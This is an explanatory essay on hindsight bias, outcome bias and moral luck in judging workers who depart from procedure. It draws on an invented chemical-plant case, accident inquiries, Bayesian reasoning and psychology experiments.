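# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging departures from procedure

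## Why the same departure can be called heroic or culpable

Pilots, clinicians, ship's officers and control-room staff sometimes depart from written procedures. Employers, investigators and courts then have to decide whether the departure was justified, usually knowing how it ended. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied how knowing a result changes people's judgement of the act that came before it. Most of that work concerns two errors, hindsight bias and outcome bias. Both matter for safety, because an organisation that punishes or rewards staff for luck gives them poor guidance about when to follow its rules.

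In an invented case, a cooling pump fails at a chemical plant and the temperature in a reactor vessel starts to climb. The emergency checklist requires the control-room operator to send a colleague to look at a drain valve before starting the standby pump, because coolant would escape through an open valve. The walk takes four minutes. The control-room panel shows the valve shut. The operator knows from maintenance records that the panel is wrong about 2% of the time, and also knows that a four-minute delay carries about a 10% chance that the vessel will overheat and burst. The operator skips the check and starts the pump.

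Suppose the valve is shut. The temperature falls, and the plant manager commends the operator for quick thinking. Now suppose the panel is wrong and the valve is open. Coolant pours out, and the vessel bursts and injures two people. The investigators write that the operator omitted a mandatory step, and the company dismisses the operator.

The two stories differ in the position of one valve, which the operator could not see. The operator had the same information, options and reasons in both. In a hundred such emergencies, about two vessels would burst if operators skipped the check and about ten if they sent the colleague. On these figures, skipping the check was the safer choice, even on the two occasions when it failed. If the delay carried only a 0.5% risk, skipping the check would instead be four times as dangerous as doing it. Even then, 98 out of every hundred operators who skipped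 it would avoid a burst, and the manager would praise some of them.

### Two biases and a neutral word

A departure from procedure is any act that differs from what the written procedure or order requires, whether or not the act was right. Much of the safety literature uses the term "violation" for a departure that someone makes knowingly. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) objects in *Just culture* that this word already implies a moral judgement that the worker is wrong and the rule is right. That is a good reason to avoid it while the judgement is still open.

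The calculations about burst vessels are an example of ex ante judgement, which means assessing a decision only by the information, options and risks available when the operator made it. Hindsight bias and outcome bias lead people away from ex ante judgement in different ways.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result more than the result's value as evidence justifies. An investigator shows this bias if he accepts the 2% and the 10%, agrees that they favoured skipping the check, and still thinks less of the decision because the vessel burst. Hindsight bias is overestimating, after learning the result, how foreseeable it was. A second investigator shows this bias if she reads the same file and says that any experienced operator would have put the chance of a faulty panel at one in four. Her reasoning from that figure may be sound, but knowing the result has inflated her estimate.

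Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, diagram two ways that knowing a bad result can lower people's opinion of a decision. It can raise the probability they assign to that result, an effect Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, and the higher probability then lowers their opinion. It can also lower their opinion directly, with the probability unchanged. To isolate the direct effect, Baron and Hershey told readers the odds. In one case, a physician decides on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Readers learn of the 8% whether the man lives or dies, so if the physician's decision looks worse after a death, a revised estimate of the risk should not be the reason.

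One explanation Baron and Hershey offer is that a good outcome draws attention to the arguments for a decision and a bad outcome to those against it. In the plant, people would focus on the skipped check if the vessel burst, but on how little time there was if it was saved. Outside the laboratory, hindsight bias and outcome bias can also combine to distort a judgement more than either would alone.

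An outcome effect is any measured difference in how people judge identical acts with different results. The term is neutral because the difference is not always a mistake. Someone who does not know what the operator knew can sometimes learn a little about it from the result.

### Reason's classification of departures

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) distinguished success from correctness. He considered an act successful if it achieved its immediate objective, but a successful act could still be reckless or negligent. In the qualitative study *Medication safety in community pharmacy*, a pharmacy owner made much the same point from practice, saying that protocols give the patient the best chance, but that a patient can also do well by luck after a breach.

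Reason (2008) sets out the fuller scheme, which has twelve categories, in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*. He first asks whether the task had a good rule, a bad one that was wrong or unsuitable for the circumstances, or none. He then asks whether the person followed the rule, and whether the action was psychologically rewarding, meaning that it satisfied a personal goal such as saving effort or enjoying a thrill. Two categories, sabotage and deliberate working-to-rule in a labour dispute, cover ill will.

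Where a rule exists, correctness in this scheme officially depends on how accurately the person perceived the hazard, not on the result. Someone who recognises that a procedure does not suit the situation and acts to reduce the risk is likely to act correctly. Reason lets the result decide only where there is no rule. An improvisation then counts as correct if its outcome is good or acceptable and as mistaken if not, though he concedes that the failure may be unlucky too.

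In practice, the outcome still influences how people judge a departure from procedure, because they often learn from it whether the rule was any good. On 6 July 1988 a gas explosion struck the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform. The emergency procedure told everyone to muster in the galley area, near the top. More than an hour later a fireball hit that area, and most of those who had complied died. The survivors included divers who had ignored the instruction, gone down to the bottom of the platform and used a rope and a ladder to reach a rescue boat. Reason classifies the first group's actions as mistaken compliance and the divers' as correct violation. If the fire had died down within the hour, the same muster would have looked like sound discipline, and the divers would have looked like men who had wandered off during an emergency. They may have read the danger better than whoever wrote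 the procedure, in which case Reason's label fits them regardless of the outcome. Judging whether they did requires knowing what they could see and infer before the fireball.

Nelson won at Copenhagen after disregarding an order to disengage, and Robert E. Lee won at Chancellorsville after splitting his army in the face of a superior force. Reason remarks that usually only the outcome of a battle settles whether such a deviation was correct.

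The table below combines Reason's scheme, without the personal rewards and the ill will, with the result of the departure. The last two columns, which are not from Reason, list the reactions one would expect if results drive praise and blame. Experiments and disciplinary records are needed to show how far they do.

| Rule and act | Reason's label | Likely reaction if it ends well | Likely reaction if it ends badly |
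|---|---|---|---|
| Good rule, followed | Correct compliance | None; this is routine | Sympathy for bad luck |
| Good rule, not followed | Incorrect violation or mistaken circumvention | None, or praise for initiative | Blame for breaking the rule |
| Bad rule, followed | Incorrect or mistaken compliance | None; the flaw stays hidden | Blame for inflexibility |
| Bad rule, not followed | Correct violation | Praise, sometimes as heroism | Blame for breaking the rule |
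| No rule | Correct or mistaken improvisation | Praise for resourcefulness | Blame for poor judgement |

People mainly praise those who departed from a rule, or had none, and succeeded, but they can blame almost anyone who was present when things went wrong. The outcome matters most after a departure, since success can make a reckless act look like initiative and failure can make a sensible adaptation look like indiscipline. When someone follows a rule and things go well, people take little notice, even if the rule was dangerous.

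Many departures from procedure attract no reaction. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so the immediate way to do the job was to stand between the wagons as they met. Usually this got the wagons coupled. Reason reports that in the railway's last years an unacceptable number of shunters died each year, trapped between the buffers. He also cites a survey of about 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England, in which only 10% used the procedures while doing maintenance and 51% of managers relied on unofficial notes of how to do a job.

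Figures like these weaken a common inference, in which investigators look back from an accident, find a departure and name it as a cause. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, points out that safe work may contain just as many departures. A study of accidents alone cannot show whether it does. He calls the investigators' findings tautologies. That may go too far, since some departures plainly do raise the risk, and Reason stresses that an error is harder to survive during a departure. But to show that a particular departure is dangerous, investigators need to know how often it happens when nothing goes wrong.

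### Dekker's double bind

Dekker contrasts two models of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the best and safest way to do a job, following it is a simple matter of "if this, then that", and safety comes from compliance. In the second, a procedure is one resource among several. No procedure can specify every circumstance in which it applies, so safety depends on people who can judge when and how to adapt it. Dekker favours the second model. In *A cognitive approach to safe violations*, Besnard and Greathead (2003) likewise use a nuclear accident and a crash-landing to argue that violations do not always make a system less safe.

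Operators who meet a surprise while following a procedure face what Dekker calls a double bind, an idea he takes from David Woods and Lawrence Shattuck. If harm follows, those who stuck to the procedure despite signs that it did not fit are blamed for inflexibility, and those who adapted it without full knowledge of the situation are blamed for non-compliance. When choosing, operators may be unable to tell which mistake they are closer to making.

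Dekker's main example is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. The pilots smelled something burning and then saw smoke. Drawing on a newspaper account, Dekker describes a co-pilot who wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early, and a captain who insisted on working through the smoke and fire checklists while the fire grew. Readers can easily conclude that the captain's adherence to procedure caused the crash.

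The official inquiry does not support that conclusion. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*, the crew took the smoke for an air-conditioning fault and did not know that a fire was spreading above the ceiling. That space had no detector, and regulations did not require one. The Board calculated that the pilots could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had started their descent to the airport at their first urgency call, 17 minutes before the crash. It also found that they had no procedures or training directing them to hunt for the source of smoke and prepare quickly to land.

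The case illustrates the dilemma, but it cannot show that adapting would have saved anyone. Dekker himself acknowledges that the crew could not be sure how serious the aircraft's condition was or what a faster descent would achieve. If the captain had rushed, the aircraft would still have been lost, and critics might now fault him for abandoning the checklist.

Dekker thinks stricter enforcement does not remove the bind and may make it worse. Operators who fear punishment will want more evidence before they adapt, and gathering it takes time that an emergency may not allow. The plant that dismissed its operator should expect the next operator to send the colleague and wait. But if operators are given more leeway, those who lack the skill to adapt will make more adaptations that fail. Dekker wants organisations to study the gap between procedure and practice and to train people to judge when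 to adapt, though he admits that how to train them remains elusive.

Reason (1997) rejected a blanket amnesty for departures from procedure and proposed a just culture, a policy that separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct so that people report errors without fear of unfair punishment. To draw the line, he recommended Neil Johnston's substitution test, under which the assessor considers whether a comparably qualified person, seeing events as they unfolded, might have done the same. The test concerns what people knew at the time, but Reason's decision tree for grading blame starts from an accident or near miss. Dekker (2008) doubts that any such line can be clear in advance, because people attribute culpability to an act afterwards.

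A just culture needs reports of near misses above all. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in harm but by chance did not, as when the panel is wrong but a passing technician happens to shut the valve. SKYbrary's *Hindsight and Outcome Bias* (2022), a reference page for aviation staff, warns that how an event ends may influence whether anyone reports it. If so, an organisation will hear least about the risky departures that, by luck, have not yet caused harm.

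Researchers have mostly used vignette experiments to measure how much the result of a departure affects people's judgement of it. Participants rate a written case in which the researcher varies one detail, here the result. Each person sees one version of the case in a between-subjects design and several in a within-subjects design. Being able to compare versions makes small differences easier to detect, but Baron and Hershey note that it also tends to shrink them, because people remember their earlier answers. Researchers can also check records of real rewards and penalties to see whether anything similar happens when careers are at stake.

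The most direct way to try to judge a departure without its result is outcome-blind review, in which the reviewers do not know how the decision turned out. The chemical plant could give reviewers the temperatures, the panel reading, the maintenance records and the checklist, describe events only up to the moment the operator reached for the pump, and ask them whether to skip the valve.

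## When a result is fair evidence about a decision

Reviewers who do not know that a vessel burst cannot be biased by that result. But they also lose any evidence it offers about the operator's decision, and scholars disagree about how much that is.

### A decision as a bet

One view is that reviewers lose nothing by ignoring the result. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that every real decision is a bet, so its quality depends on the stakes and the odds, not on how it turns out. Baron and Hershey quote him at the start of their paper and add that advice can draw only on what is known before the decision. Someone advising the plant operator could have used the 2% chance of a faulty panel and the 10% risk from delay, but not the true position of the valve. The advice "start the pump unless the panel is wrong" would help only someone who already knew whether the panel was wrong.

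A judge who knows everything the operator knew should ignore the result when assessing the decision, but judges often know less. Baron and Hershey use "actor information" for what only the decision maker knew at the time, "judge information" for what only the judge knows later, and "joint information" for what both know. The result is judge information. It could not have improved the decision, but it may be a clue to actor information that the judge is missing. Baron and Hershey discuss an earlier experiment about a nurse who leaves a bed railing down. A supervisor who hears that the patient fell out may reasonably suspect that the patient had been restless and that the nurse could see it.

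The same two psychologists returned to the point in *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992). They write that a result can be a "valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality" when the judge knows less than the decision maker knew or should have known. The legal scholar Sanchirico quotes that sentence in *Finding Error* (2003) and gives two conditions for using a result to judge what someone else knew or should have known. The person may have been in a position to know the risk, and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they learned from it. Both conditions are common after an accident. An operator who has watched a panel all night knows things that are not in any log, and one who faces dismissal has good reason not to mention a flickering light.

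People can also use results to revise their estimate of the odds. If the plant finds three faulty panels in a month, it should stop relying on the 2% estimate and perhaps rewrite the checklist. These faults don't count against an operator who had only the old records to go on.

### Bayes' rule with numbers

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. To apply it here, an assessor needs a starting probability that the departure was sound, meaning right on what the operator knew, and the rates at which sound and unsound departures fail:

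P(sound | failure) = P(sound) × P(failure | sound) ÷ [P(sound) × P(failure | sound) + P(unsound) × P(failure | unsound)]

Suppose the assessor starts at 0.5, and that 1% of sound departures fail and 3% of unsound ones. The two possible results then give:

- After a failure: 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.25
- After a success: 0.5 × 0.99 ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 0.505

If half of 10,000 departures are sound, and 50 of the sound ones and 150 of the unsound ones fail, then one failure in four follows a sound decision. The successes are split almost evenly, with 4,950 following sound decisions and 4,850 following unsound ones. In a reliable system, success is almost no evidence that a decision was sound, because unsound decisions nearly always succeed too. If an operator's departures were either all sound or all unsound, it would take 54 successes to offset the evidence from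 one failure.

Other inputs give very different answers. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Chance it was sound, before the result | Sound departures that fail | Unsound departures that fail | Chance it was sound, after success | Chance it was sound, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable system | 0.5 | 1% | 3% | 0.505 | 0.25 |
| Very hazardous task | 0.5 | 30% | 90% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
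| Unsound departures far riskier | 0.5 | 1% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Operator with a strong reputation | 0.9 | 1% | 3% | 0.902 | 0.75 |
| Equal failure rates | 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strength of a failure as evidence depends on the ratio between the failure rates of sound and unsound departures, and the strength of a success depends on the ratio between their success rates. Success is therefore good evidence only where unsound departures usually fail, as in the very hazardous task. The conclusion also depends on the starting belief, so when an operator with a strong reputation has a failure, the decision was still probably sound.

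The chemical plant is an example of equal failure rates. Skipping the check leads to a burst 2% of the time, whether the delay carries a 10% risk or a 0.5% risk. The risk from the delay determines whether skipping was wise. If that risk is the only thing the investigators do not know, the burst is no evidence about the decision. The soundness of a departure depends as much on the course the operator rejected as on the one they chose, and a result shows only how the chosen course went.

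Pooling different situations can even reverse what a failure implies about the decision. Suppose sound departures happen mostly in emergencies, where 20% fail, and unsound ones are mostly shortcuts on quiet days, where 1% fail. An assessor who pools them should take a failure as strong evidence that the decision was sound. The remedy is to use failure rates from comparable situations, if they are available.

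Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, bases a legal test on the same ratio. A result is relevant to the extent that it is more likely if one side's story is true than if the other's is. Her main example is *Sherrod v. Berry*, in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer said the driver had moved quickly, as if for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. A search found no weapon. Most of the appeal judges held that this was irrelevant, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin's test gives the dissenters some support, since an unarmed man has less reason to move as if drawing a gun. The jury could use the result to work out what the officer saw and still judge him only on that.

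### When the judge has the whole file

Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that a result can inform even a judge who has all the evidence the operator had, because it is often hard to tell what a body of evidence supports.

Suppose an investigator reads the plant's messy maintenance records and thinks it 95% likely that they point to a 2% fault rate in the panel and 5% likely that they point to 25%. She then learns that the panel was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the second reading rises from 5% to about 40%, and her best estimate of the fault rate rises from roughly 3% to 11%. An observer might call this hindsight bias, but she has reasoned correctly. She would have gone too far if she had raised her estimate to 25%. Hedden accepts that people can shift more than the evidence warrants, or shift for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

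The philosopher Aaron Bronfman defends a similar view in *Rationality in Hindsight* and considers the objection that it is unfair to criticise a prediction using facts the predictor could not have had. He argues that claims about what it is rational to expect imply predictions, so events can count for or against them, much as warmer temperatures count against a theory that predicted cooling. That seems right about evidence, but I would still give the objection some weight when judging blame. If an investigator who had weeks thought the innocent reading 95% likely, an operator who had a few minutes was hardly at fault for relying on it.

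Hindsight bias can also arise when people say what they would have predicted without knowing the result, and let the result raise their answer. Sanchirico regards this form as plainly irrational.

### Bias as movement beyond the evidence

Bias can now be defined exactly as a change in probability beyond what Bayes' rule warrants. If an assessor in the reliable system starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.10 after a failure, the evidence warrants a fall of 0.25, and the other 0.15 is bias. If the same assessor rises from 0.5 to 0.70 after a success, the evidence warrants a rise of only about 0.005, and the other 0.195 or so is bias. So in a reliable system, praise based only on a good result is harder to defend than suspicion after a bad one.

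To measure bias in this sense, a researcher needs to know the assessor's starting belief, the failure rates, and roughly what the operator knew that the assessor did not. Baron and Hershey did not need most of this because they told participants the odds. The result then gave participants no reason to change their judgment of the decision, so any difference between judgments after good and bad results counted as bias. Baron and Hershey admit that some participants may not have believed they had all the information.

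Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared people's judgements of whether an auditor had been negligent with the answers Bayes' rule gave from those people's own prior beliefs. People overreacted to bad results when the calculated probability of negligence was fairly low, and underreacted when it was fairly high. Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007), in *Judging Auditor Negligence*, put the crossover at 40%. They also found that most existing remedies, which work by making people rely less on results, made the underreaction worse. Auditing is very different from control-room work, but the finding undermines the assumption that relying less on results always improves judgement.

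Investigators of real accidents seldom have the numbers for such a comparison, because hardly anyone counts the departures that ended well.

Observers could also mistake correct reasoning for bias. Suppose the plant punishes an operator whenever a departure was more likely unsound than sound. In the example of 10,000 departures, the decision was unsound in 75% of failures and slightly under 50% of successes. An assessor who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would punish all 200 operators whose departures failed, including 50 who had decided well. The 4,850 whose unsound departures succeeded would go unpunished. To an outsider, this would look the same as punishing bad luck. A record of punishing only failures is therefore not enough to prove bias, though it does show that the policy catches very few of the operators who decided badly.

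Hershey and Baron's 1992 article criticised research on judgement by outcomes for failing to establish that such judgement was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their argument was a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "bad decisions cause bad results" to "this bad result came from a bad decision". The inference is invalid as a deduction but reasonable as a claim about probability, provided that bad decisions do fail more often than good ones and the assessor takes into account how likely a bad decision seemed before the result was known. Lipshitz makes a stronger point in saying that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether it is a bias.

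### Reasons for holding people to results anyway

An employer or a court may attach consequences to results for reasons other than finding out who decided badly. Each reason might support blame, a judgement that the person decided badly, or only liability, a duty to bear some of the cost.

The best-developed argument concerns incentives. The economist Bengt Holmström set out what economists now call the informativeness principle in a 1979 paper, *Moral Hazard and Observability*. An employer wants effort from a worker but cannot observe it. The principle is that pay should depend on any measure that carries information about effort beyond what the other measures in the contract already carry. In the simple case of an employer who is indifferent to risk and a worker who dislikes it, the best contract satisfies

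1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ × f_a(x | a) ÷ f(x | a)

Here w(x) is the pay for result x, and u′ is how much the worker values a little more money. The probability of the result at effort a is f, and f_a is how that probability changes with a little more effort. The constant λ reflects the need to make the job worth taking, and μ reflects the need to motivate effort. Pay is higher for results that extra effort makes more likely. If effort doesn't change the chance of a result, f_a is zero and pay should not vary with that result.

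This case for punishing the plant operator is weaker than it looks. If the logs and recordings already show what the operator knew and did, the burst adds no information, and a pay cut only exposes the operator to more risk. Even where the principle does justify a penalty, the penalty does not imply blame. The employer designs the contract so that the worker will choose the intended effort, and in the model the worker does. A worker with a bad result still loses money, even though everyone who understands the contract knows that the worker chose the intended effort.

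Deterrence also depends on which bad results the company penalizes. Suppose every burst costs the operator on duty the same fine. Skipping the check then carries a 2% chance of a fine and waiting carries a 10% chance, so the operator has a reason to skip the check, which is the safer course. If the company instead fines only bursts that follow a departure from procedure, waiting carries no chance of a fine, and the operator has a reason to wait even though five times as many vessels will burst. Companies that investigate departures more harshly than compliance are closer to this second policy.

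Baron and Hershey suggest that punishing people in proportion to the harm they cause may set clearer precedents, even when the judge knows what the actor knew. They compare this to the utilitarian rationale for "punishing the innocent", which implies that the penalty need not match the actor's fault.

Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, argues that courts should disregard results in most cases, even assuming they use them rationally, because rational use can still skew a court's view of what people did and distort people's incentives to comply with the standard. Pelled makes exceptions where the result could count for or against the defendant, and where the law otherwise gives people too little reason to comply. The first exception will often not cover workplace inquiries, because they follow failures, such as a burst vessel, rather than successes.

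Compensation is the simplest of the three. The two people injured at the plant need money for treatment whether or not the operator chose well, and an employer or insurer can pay it without finding anyone at fault. Negligence law does require fault, but Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) explain that whether a defendant breached a duty of care depends on what the defendant knew before the injury.

### Moral luck

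Some philosophers think results may matter to blame itself. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, illustrate the problem with two drivers. Sally drinks too much and kills a child who stumbles in front of her car as she drives home. John drinks just as much but drives home without meeting anyone. Many people feel that Sally is more to blame. That judgment contradicts the control principle, which many also accept. It holds that people are morally responsible only for what is under their control, and neither driver controlled where the child was.

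Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made the problem famous in essays that share the title *Moral Luck*. Nagel argued that luck also influences the situations people face and the characters they bring to them, so someone who applied the control principle strictly could blame people for very little. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander feels, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think less of him if he shrugged the death off.

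People may blame Sally more than John because they treat her accident as evidence that she was drunker or drove faster. Rosebury (2009), in *Reply to Silcox on Moral Luck*, similarly argues that such cases look less strange once we consider that the person acting and the person watching have different duties to find things out. This explains some of the intuition, but the philosophers' example stipulates that the two drivers behaved identically. When Kneer and Machery had people compare a lucky and an unlucky agent directly, the vast majority blamed them equally, although punishment depended more on the result.

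Kneer and Machery also warn against confusing two kinds of probability. After an accident, it may be reasonable to think the accident was more likely than one had supposed. But ethics and criminal law generally define negligence by the risk at the time of the act, so the higher estimate made afterwards does not by itself make Sally more negligent than John. This is compatible with Hedden's argument if the assessor uses the result only to improve an estimate of the earlier risk.

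For departures from procedure, I think the control principle is right about results but unworkable if it goes much further. The plant operator controlled whether to skip the check but not the valve, so the blame should be the same whether or not the vessel burst. The operator also had no control over being on shift when the pump failed. A more reckless colleague may have been asleep at home, and will never have to explain a decision they didn't face. A review can't correct for that, so it has to take the situation as given and judge the operator's choice. If the choice was sound and the vessel burst anyway, the operator may still want to visit the two injured people in hospital, and the company should not treat the visit as an admission of fault.

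## Experiments on how results change the judgement of identical decisions

An investigator at the chemical plant would see only one outcome, but researchers can write vignettes that give the same decision different outcomes. Psychologists have done this with wars, heart operations, card games and a toddler left beside a bath. The participants were ordinary people, mostly students and paid online volunteers.

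Many of these researchers report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Foreseeability after the fact

The experiments in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) tested only judgements of probability. About 370 students in Israel read short accounts of events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible endings. Some students were not told which ending had happened. The others were told that a particular one had, although for most of them this was untrue. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

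In one group, students who knew no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, hearing an ending raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points overall.

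The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they thought the British had won, and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. An investigator who knows that a vessel burst may likewise find a 2% fault rate in the maintenance records more striking than the operator did.

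This rise may not be an error, since Fischhoff acknowledged that people might learn something about colonial wars from how one of them ended. The results of his next two experiments are harder to explain that way. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and he asked another group to guess what students who did not know it had answered. Knowing the ending was no help with either task, but it still raised the estimates by 9.2 and 8.7 points, respectively. The guessing task is similar to a reviewer's task of working out what an operator could have foreseen.

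Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect size (d) of 0.60, but FORRT records the attempts by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025) as failures. The ten-point figure is therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which later experiments with different stories also found.

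### A risky operation and a pack of cards

Baron and Hershey tested whether the result would still affect people's judgement when they already knew the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One was the physician's decision to perform the bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. Each student rated it with both endings, at widely separated points in the questionnaire. The ratings averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The average gap across all the matched pairs was 0.70. But in 46% of pairs the student gave the same rating for both endings, and in 9% the student gave a higher rating for the failure.

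The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the story revealed. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. After an accident, people usually don't know how the rejected option would have turned out, so an operator rarely benefits from a comparison with it.

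The students in these experiments could see that some cases differed only in their endings, and might have guessed that the ending was supposed to matter. The last experiment removed that clue. In it, 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making imagined that a classmate had placed two bets for both of them, one on an ordinary deck and one on a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. Each red card won them $20 apiece. The students then said whether they would let the classmate bet for them again, and how much they would pay or accept for it.

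Twenty-nine students read that the classmate started with the mystery deck, then switched decks, and won both bets. Of these, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide and one became less willing. Another 29 read that the classmate made the same choices and lost both bets. Three of them became more willing and 12 less. The losing classmate had decided better, because drawing a black card suggests that the mystery deck holds few red ones, which is a reason to switch. The winning classmate switched after drawing a red card, which was a reason to stay.

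The effect was small when Baron and Hershey took the most care to exclude other explanations. They told 29 students that other hospital staff performed the operation, that the physician knew nothing more than the students did, and that there was nothing more to discover. They kept only the ratings of students who said that outcomes should not count. Those ratings still differed with the outcome, by 2.9 points on a 60-point scale.

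### The replication, and what people say about results

Twenty students are too few to show how large an effect is, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version of the first experiment in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They preregistered it, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Their final sample was 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending of the bypass case. Participants had to correctly answer that 8% of patients die from the operation before they could continue.

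Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These effects are large, but even the physician whose operation failed got an average rating slightly above zero, so the typical participant thought less of the decision without calling it wrong.

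Neither this study nor the original included people who did not know the result, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from success raising the ratings and how much from failure lowering them.

Most of Aiyer and colleagues' online participants thought that people should take the outcome into account when evaluating decisions. The average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and only 44 people said that they should not. Baron and Hershey had put a similar question to eight of their undergraduates, and seven said that outcomes should not count. The two groups may really have disagreed, but the online participants may also have read the question differently, since "taking the outcome into account" could mean weighing the possible outcomes beforehand, as a good physician does.

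The 44 people who said outcomes should not count still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The effect size was d = 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.21 and 1.08. Four of Baron and Hershey's students said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher. An investigator's assurance that the result did not affect their judgement is therefore weak evidence.

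Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people in the same situation would have gone ahead with the operation. Agreement averaged 4.04 out of 5 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. The difference is small and came from an exploratory analysis. But the question resembles the substitution test, and an assessor who knows the outcome may not be able to apply that test impartially.

### From a bad result to blame

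Baron and Hershey stated the odds to prevent hindsight bias. Accident investigators usually have to estimate the odds themselves, and Kneer and Machery studied how people judge a decision when they have to do the same. In their story, a mother is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the full tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one version she returns to find him standing where she left him, and in the other she finds him dead in the water.

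In one study, 566 Americans each read one ending. They rated either how wrong it was to leave the boy or how much punishment the mother deserved, and then answered questions about the risk and about what was in her mind. Their answers suggest a chain of judgements:

1. The bad ending made the accident seem more probable. People who read that the boy drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% among the others (d = 0.41). Both figures are surely far above the real risk, so they may mostly express how dangerous the act felt.
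2. The mother then seemed more negligent. Agreement that she should have believed an accident was likely averaged 5.72 out of 7 after the drowning and 5.18 otherwise (d = 0.30).
3. Leaving the boy then seemed more wrong, at 6.00 out of 7 against 5.17 (d = 0.52).

The ending did not significantly change what people thought the mother had known or believed. They thought she should have seen the danger, but did not accuse her of seeing it and ignoring it.

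Kneer and Machery used mediation analysis to check whether the steps are connected. This method estimates how much of a factor's effect on one judgement passes through another judgement. The ending affected perceived negligence almost entirely through perceived probability, and part of its effect on wrongness passed through perceived negligence.

Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023) tested whether the outcome of a decision changes how much people blame the person who made it. The main character, Ms Russel, grows strawberries and houses her pickers beside a river that has flooded before. In previous years she took precautions against flooding, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, while in the other an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker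 and his two children. Each of the 169 American participants read one ending.

The flood increased blame (d = 0.70). People who read about it thought Ms Russel's reasons for expecting a dry year were weaker. They were then more inclined to say that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, and they blamed her more. The flood had no significant further effect on blame once the analysis controlled for these two judgements, although a sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

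Punishment depended more directly on the result. The flood increased punishment (d = 1.18), and perceived risk and negligence explained only about a third of the increase. The rest appeared to be a direct response to the deaths in this analysis. A manager who corrects an inflated estimate of the risk might therefore judge the operator's carelessness fairly and still impose a harsher penalty because two people were hurt.

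### Reading both endings

The effect shrinks when each person reads both endings. Kneer and Machery gave 196 people one ending of the bath story and 95 others both. Kneer and Skoczeń gave both endings of the flood story to a new group of 84. The table shows d for each design. Its first two rows compare the online replication of the bypass case with the original, so the participants differ as well as the design. Also, d is calculated differently when the same people give both ratings, so the exact ratios mean little, but in every row the effect is smaller when people read both endings.

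| Judgement | Each person read one ending | Each person read both |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's decision to operate (Aiyer and colleagues; Baron and Hershey) | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient's decision to have the operation (same studies) | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Mother's blame (Kneer and Machery) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Mother's punishment (same study) | 0.79 | 0.47 |
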